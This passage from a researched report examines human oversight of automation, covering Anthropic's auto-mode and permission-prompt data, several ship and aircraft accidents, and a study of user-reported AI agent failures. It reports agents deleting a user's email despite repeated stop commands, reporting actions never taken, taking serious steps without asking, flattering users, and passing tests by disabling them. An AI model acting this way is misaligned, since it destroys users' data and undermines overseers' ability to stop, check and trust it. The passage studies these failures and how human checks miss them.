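When the agent presented a plan instead of a single action, users rejected it 39% of the time, so they were willing to refuse when the question seemed worth their attention. In He and colleagues' experiment, most people trusted even the flawed plans, but they were working on made-up errands, whereas Claude Code's users have to depend on the software it writes. Users can also conveniently ask for changes by rejecting a plan, so the 39% may include many sound plans that weren't quite what the user wanted.

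A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission requests, and 62% of users had at some time used that mode or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

Anthropic also paid for a test of whether people notice danger. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers do coding work with the agent and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

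| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, so human approval was a poor safeguard, at least in this setting. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had little to lose because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. People might read a command more carefully if it could delete their own photographs.

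Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue may well explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Someone who approves requests without reading them gets through more in an hour and is therefore more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomly assigned the position of the dangerous command, which would be needed to rule out this explanation.

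Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety system had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode. If careful people choose manual approval for risky jobs, the manual sessions will contain more harm even if their checking helps.

Anthropic was describing its own product and explaining a change it had already decided to make. It benefits when people let the agent work for longer, and it says business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more proposed code changes. This does not make the figures false, and no outsider has comparable records. But Anthropic chose which comparisons to run and publish, and it did not report how anxious or in control users felt.

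### Why people delegate to systems that worry them

Stated unease and growing delegation seem to conflict partly because the answers being compared are about different things. A driver may fear a car with no steering wheel but like one that keeps its distance from the lorry in front. The overlaps in the Pew and AAA surveys show that many people hold both views, but not why they go on to delegate more.

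People may simply get used to automation. In AAA's 2016 survey, drivers whose cars had some automated features trusted the technology more than other drivers did. The drivers who borrowed cars for a month became more relaxed over that time. But familiarity does not seem to reduce concern about AI in general, and people can become comfortable with their own chatbot while worrying more about other people's. According to Gottfried and colleagues, adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet concern has risen most among adults under 30.

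Automatic approval could also become more common with experience because cautious users quit, even if nobody's habits changed. Suppose 100 people start using an agent, and 20 always approve its actions automatically while 80 never do. If 60 of the 80 quit, the recorded rate of automatic approval rises from 20% to 50%. To separate this selection effect from familiarity, Anthropic could follow the same people from their first session and report the early habits of both those who left and those who stayed. Researchers could also give an agent to randomly chosen workers who had not asked for one.

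Fatigue with prompts would explain why people switch them off, but not why they started using the agent. If fatigue is the cause, people should read requests less carefully as the requests accumulate, and more carefully again after a break. A researcher could test this by randomly varying how many harmless requests people see before a dangerous one, and timing how long they look at each. If people approve dangerous commands as readily at the start of the day as at the end, fatigue is probably not the reason, and they may never have understood the commands or thought that checking them was their job.

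People may also delegate tasks despite remaining uneasy, because it saves them trouble. The owner who adjusted his Nest from bed did not need to understand how it learned. If convenience is the main reason, people should delegate less when an agent is slow or expensive, even if they trust it just as much. The assistant in Dizon and colleagues' experiment saved no measurable time, so the experiment is a weak test of this. Researchers could vary the time saved and ask about trust and anxiety separately.

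Anthropic's change of default could help test some of these explanations. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans ran in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, though large companies initially had to opt in. Automatic approval will therefore rise on the affected plans even if users' trust in the agent has not increased. The share of users who switch back would be more informative. It would be even more so if Anthropic also asked a random sample of users who switched back and users who didn't how anxious they felt at the end of a session and whether they knew how to stop the agent.

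## Investigations of accidents and reported failures

Usage records show when people stopped a machine, but not what happened when they needed to and didn't. Accident investigators start with such cases and trace their causes.

### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 10:25 the next evening, it ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought the ship was in the Boston shipping lanes, about 17 miles away. The grounding injured nobody, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

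The Royal Majesty's autopilot followed a planned route using positions from a GPS receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the antenna cable had come loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's last known position, heading and speed. This estimate did not allow for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship west. The ship drifted only about half a mile an hour on average, but after about 33 hours it was 17 miles off course.

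When the ship's GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, it chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small type for the rest of the voyage. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked, and the installer had not connected its external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send no position or to keep sending the same one. The main display therefore continued to show the ship on its planned route.

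The officers relied on a different alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate were more than 200 metres apart. It had usually gone off during earlier spells of poor reception. This time, the autopilot was comparing two dead-reckoning estimates based on the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed. The officers also marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took that position from the same GPS receiver.

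Two other instruments could have revealed the error. The depth alarm might have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, its harbour setting. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and GPS positions at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, since the ship must by then have been more than ten miles off course, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking.

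At about 6:45 p.m., the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one. He couldn't see the buoy through the glare of the setting sun, and he thought the displays made confirmation unnecessary. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and never saw the next buoy, but he told the ship's master that he had. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the lanes cannot normally see, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer took no action.

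At about 10:20 the ship suddenly veered, and the second officer switched to manual steering at once. He could have done this at any time during his watch but had seen no need to until then.

The NTSB found that the probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, flaws in the design of the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs.

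### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously injured. A captain still in training on the 777 was flying while an instructor monitored him and a third pilot observed.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) describes how the aircraft came to be too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode that flies to an altitude set on the panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the plane began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. According to Informa Markets, the levers then stay where they are until the pilot or the automatic flight system moves them.

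The cockpit display labels this mode "HOLD", but none of the three pilots noticed the change. At 500 feet the engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the correct rate of about 700. The airspeed was still falling, but it had just reached the correct 137 knots, so a quick glance at it could have reassured the pilots. The aircraft's low-speed alert was designed to prevent stalls at cruising altitude, and its design did not account for the engines' response time or the aircraft's low height on approach.

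The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow. They began to abort the landing below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. An aircraft descending at 1,200 feet a minute loses 200 feet in ten seconds.

The pilot told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD, according to UPI's *NTSB* (2013). Two pilots who had taken a class with him that April said the instructor had specifically warned that the autothrottle would not re-engage by itself. If he heard the warning, he did not apply it, like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study who forgot to include disconnecting the autothrottle when they described an aborted take-off.

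The automation could also have prevented the crash by chance. Each pilot had a switch for his flight director, which displays guidance for steering the aircraft. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both switches off for a visual approach and then turning one back on. This crew followed it only loosely, and the two switches were never off at the same time. If both had been off, even briefly, the autothrottle would have started to maintain 137 knots.

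Unlike most of the people in this research, the pilot left some record of anxiety. Others in the cockpit said he had appeared nervous, according to *Asiana pilot worried about landing before crash in San Francisco* (Los Angeles Times, 2013). He found the prospect of landing manually "very stressful" and felt he could not admit doubts because other pilots at the airline had done it (*Asiana pilot says landing was 'very stressful' before crash*, Los Angeles Times). But the Flight Safety Foundation account links his stress to controlling the descent and staying lined up with the runway, while he relied on the autothrottle for speed.

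The pilot was therefore anxious about what he had to do himself and apparently not about the automation. Shneiderman had expected the machine to make users anxious. Worry about the descent may have drawn his attention away from the airspeed, but this is speculation. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to the crew's expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

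Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled with its nose high. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail, for up to about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again if the sensor reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches.

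Lion Air flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report a year later. From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. No message mentioned MCAS, the software that automatically pushed the nose down, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. On earlier 737s, pilots could stop automatic nose-down stabiliser movement by pulling back on the column, but this did not stop MCAS.

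MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming the nose back up while the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which suggests they thought the instruments were the main problem. The captain then handed over the controls, apparently without explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer's corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea less than 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

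The evening before, a different crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, trimmed by hand and landed safely. Their maintenance log entry mentioned neither the shaking column nor the switches, so the next crew did not learn how they had solved the problem.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By then, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration had described the fault to airlines and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The crew did so within about a minute of the first activation. But the engines were still at take-off power, and at the resulting high speed, the force of the air on the tail can make the trim wheel extremely hard to turn by hand. The first officer tried to turn it and said it was not working.

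About two and a half minutes later, the recorder showed two short electric trim inputs, so the crew had probably turned the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds afterwards. The aircraft hit the ground about six minutes after take-off.

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the use of a single sensor, the missing information about MCAS, a badly calibrated replacement part, the incomplete log entry, and how the crew flew the aircraft and communicated. In a 2019 report on Boeing's safety assessment, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to a stabiliser that moved by itself, but without the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten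 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

This is better evidence that designers misjudge users than the remarks Woods and Sarter collected, because Boeing made its prediction before the aircraft entered service. But the prediction was about how fast pilots would act, not whether they would be anxious.

### Three ways to lose control

People had lost control in each of these accidents, but they lacked different things.

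| What people lacked | Clearest example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness that they needed to take control | Royal Majesty, for most of the voyage | A loud alarm, or an automatic comparison with Loran-C |
| Knowledge of how to regain control | Lion Air 610 | Training on MCAS, or a full log entry from the previous crew |
| Time or means to regain control | Asiana 214 below 100 feet; Ethiopian 302 with its trim wheel | An earlier speed warning; limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser |

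Nobody on the bridge of the Royal Majesty knew that the automation needed stopping, so a stop button would not have helped. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had the equivalent of a stop button and used it. It prevented further movement of the stabiliser but did not return it to its earlier position, so the crew also needed a way to undo the movement MCAS had already commanded.

Losing awareness can lead to losing control. The Asiana pilots knew how to add power and had working engines, but by the time they realised they needed more power, they were too low to recover. One reason to follow Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously is that operators who notice a fault sooner have more time to fix it.

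### Human error or too much automation

After such accidents, people disagree about whether to blame the operators or the automation. Woods and Sarter quote industry commentator La Burthe, who attributed crashes of "trouble free aircraft" partly to "clear misuse of automation" and complained that human factors specialists opposed automation itself.

The Asiana crash offers some support both for blaming the crew and for blaming the aircraft's design. The airline acknowledged that its crew had failed to monitor the airspeed and abort the landing, but argued that they had reasonably believed the autothrottle would maintain a safe speed. According to KQED, the airline also said the aircraft should have been designed to do so. KQED reports that regulators in the United States and Europe had already warned Boeing about the problem. Asiana called the warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining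 airspeed "inadequate" (AIN, 2014). The airline had an interest in sharing the blame, but the regulators' earlier warnings support its argument.

Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB member and former airline pilot, said in remarks reported by AOPA that the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something "that it wasn't designed to do", and that his training might have misled him. Sumwalt did not think the crew were incompetent. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew had relied too much on automation they did not fully understand, but also that automation had made aviation safer, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014).

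Official findings don't settle the dispute, partly because investigators assign causes differently. The NTSB included poor equipment design in the probable cause of the Royal Majesty grounding. In the Asiana crash, it attributed the probable cause entirely to the crew's actions and omissions, and listed the automation's complexity as a contributing factor. In 2022, Ethiopian investigators named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands as the most probable cause of the flight 302 crash. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played a part, but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew managed the engines and the trim.

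Woods and Sarter argue that these accidents are breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, rather than simply the result of human error or excessive automation. On this view, the Asiana crash happened because the pilot expected the autothrottle to control the speed while it was in HOLD, a mode that left the speed to him. He could have avoided the crash if he had known about HOLD, and Boeing could have made it less likely by designing the autothrottle to resume control when the speed fell too low.

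This answer's main advantage is that it leads to more remedies. If the Royal Majesty's owner had only dismissed the second officer, the next one would have had the same silent receiver, and officers would still have taken every position from one source out of habit if the owner had only connected the alarm.

Almost any accident involving automation can be described as a "coordination breakdown", so the term explains little until investigators say which information failed to reach whom. The term also makes responsibility less clear. A pilot cannot agree with an autothrottle about who does what, as she can with a colleague. Engineers decided what the autothrottle's HOLD mode would do and managers decided how to teach it, so a breakdown between pilot and machine is also a result of their decisions.

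### Accidents that go sour

Woods and Sarter use the term "going sour" for accidents in which a series of misunderstandings, mistakes and missed actions turns a recoverable, seemingly minor event into a disaster. They took the idea from studies of operating theatres. In aviation, they suggest calling some of these crashes "managed flight into terrain", because the crew are supervising automation that is flying the aircraft.

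The Royal Majesty grounding fits this description very well. The loose cable was harmless in the open ocean, and the officers had a whole day in which any of several simple checks would have revealed it. The Lion Air crash fits less well, because the crew faced a shaking control column and conflicting instrument readings from takeoff. It better illustrates what Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle, that people have to process more information as a situation gets worse. Automation that is awkward to use therefore demands the most attention when they are busiest.

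According to Woods and Sarter, accidents of this kind are rare because several things have to go wrong together and skilled people usually interrupt the sequence. Their test for recognising one is whether people looking back ask why nobody put the available information together.

Asking why the second officer did not investigate the red lights near Nantucket partly reflects hindsight. It seems obvious that he should have because we know the lights were important. At the time, he had a map showing the ship on course and a receiver that had been reliable for years, and he had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks.

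Some criticisms of the second officer do not depend on hindsight. He had seen the buoys both by eye and on radar on earlier trips, so failing to see one should have struck him as unusual at the time. He also knew he had not seen it when he told the master he had. Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by asking what a person knew at each moment and how often the same warning signs appear on uneventful trips. In this case, it is fair to criticize him for the false report, but his failure to see the whole pattern is harder to judge.

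### Failures that users of agents report

Most failures of software agents are not officially investigated, so researchers rely on users' accounts. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded service outages and cases in which the agent was unable to do the work.

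The researchers first read posts until they had found 15 failures in each community, and used these to draft a list of categories. A language model then searched larger samples for kinds of failure that were not on the list, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions. The final list had 23 categories in seven groups. A language model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

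| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports an action it never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Flatters the user or sounds too certain |
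| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes a test by disabling it |

Users complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask before a consequential action (4.2% of failures) as about agents that asked unnecessarily (1.2%). This does not necessarily mean that agents should ask for permission more often, because people are more likely to post about a deleted file than about a small annoyance like an unnecessary question.

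Mittal and colleagues checked the model's labels against human judgements of 95 posts. When the model identified a failure, it was usually right (95% precision), but it missed about a third of those that people identified. The total is therefore probably too low, though the categories are still useful as a list of what can go wrong.

To find out how common the failures were, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each read short scenarios about five of the categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it. Users also did not always recall failures they had experienced. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but no participant had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

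Participants expected the most serious failures, including bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without permission, to be the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who had only read about it, and were more willing to delegate again.

Experience may have taught these participants that the failures were manageable, but there are two other explanations. People can report only the failures they noticed, so those who had experienced a failure tend to have met its more noticeable forms. Only 1 of 14 people said an agent had exposed their information, but others may not have found out. Almost all the participants also used agents frequently, so the survey would have missed people who quit after a bad experience.

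Participants in the study were asked how serious failures were and whether they would delegate again, but not how anxious they felt. The most common longer-term remedy described by people who had experienced a failure was changing the agent's instructions (36%). Other remedies included restricting its permissions and checking its work by hand. One person described discarding an agent's changes and redoing the job by hand, yet rated the failure as only slightly serious, so a failure with a low rating may still have involved a good deal of lost work.

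### An inbox that its owner could not protect

In February 2026, Summer Yue wrote on the social network X that an agent had deleted email from her inbox while she tried to stop it. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, where her job was to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, which the Virginia Tech students had also tried.

Yue had asked the system to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting them anyway. Screenshots she posted show that she told it several times from her phone to stop, but it continued. She wrote that she had to run to the computer hosting it "like I was defusing a bomb".

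She called the incident a rookie mistake and said the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she thought its size had made the software condense the earlier conversation to save space, losing her instruction to wait.

Yue knew she needed to take control and knew how to do it at the computer, but on her phone she had only a chat window. Typing "stop" there just sent the agent another message, whereas a button that shut down the program would not have depended on how the agent responded. Her instruction to wait was also just text in the conversation. If she had given the program permission to read her mail but not delete it, the restriction would have held even after the agent lost the instruction.

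Yue's account is first-hand and detailed, and she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her. But TechCrunch, which reported it, could not independently verify what happened to the inbox, and no outside investigator published an analysis of the agent's records. Her explanation of the lost instruction is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis. It is also unclear how many messages she could recover.

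Her comparison with defusing a bomb is one of the clearest descriptions of alarm in this evidence, and she had really lost control of the agent at the time. Before the deletions began, weeks of good results had made her confident enough to connect it to her real inbox. She did not mention in her posts being anxious about doing so.

### Missing comparisons and missing feelings

None of this evidence shows how often automation fails. Mittal and colleagues found failures in 2.7% of the posts they collected, but that is not a failure rate, because people may complete hundreds of tasks without posting about any of them. Yue's story spread because it was dramatic and because of her job, while news reports did not cover people whose agents tidied their inboxes as asked.

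Woods and Sarter report that human performance failures contribute to about 70% or 75% of aviation mishaps, and that some people take this as a reason to remove humans from the system. But the figure leaves out the accidents that people prevented. Suppose pilots contribute to 75 of 100 accidents but prevent another 500. Automation that made none of their mistakes but prevented only 300 of those 500 would leave 225 accidents, made up of the 25 that pilots did not contribute to and the 200 that the automation failed to prevent.

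The Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash is valuable because its pilots prevented an accident. Investigators could compare two crews who had the same aircraft and the same fault, though this was not a controlled experiment, because the first crew had an extra pilot. Few people outside the airline would have heard of the earlier flight if the crash had not followed.

Investigators also learn little about how people felt. The crews in the 737 MAX crashes died, and survivors of other accidents describe their feelings afterwards, when they know the outcome and may face blame. The NTSB recorded how much the Royal Majesty's second officer had slept and whether he had been drinking, but its clearest mention of his feelings is that he was alarmed when the ship veered, about five minutes before it ran aground.
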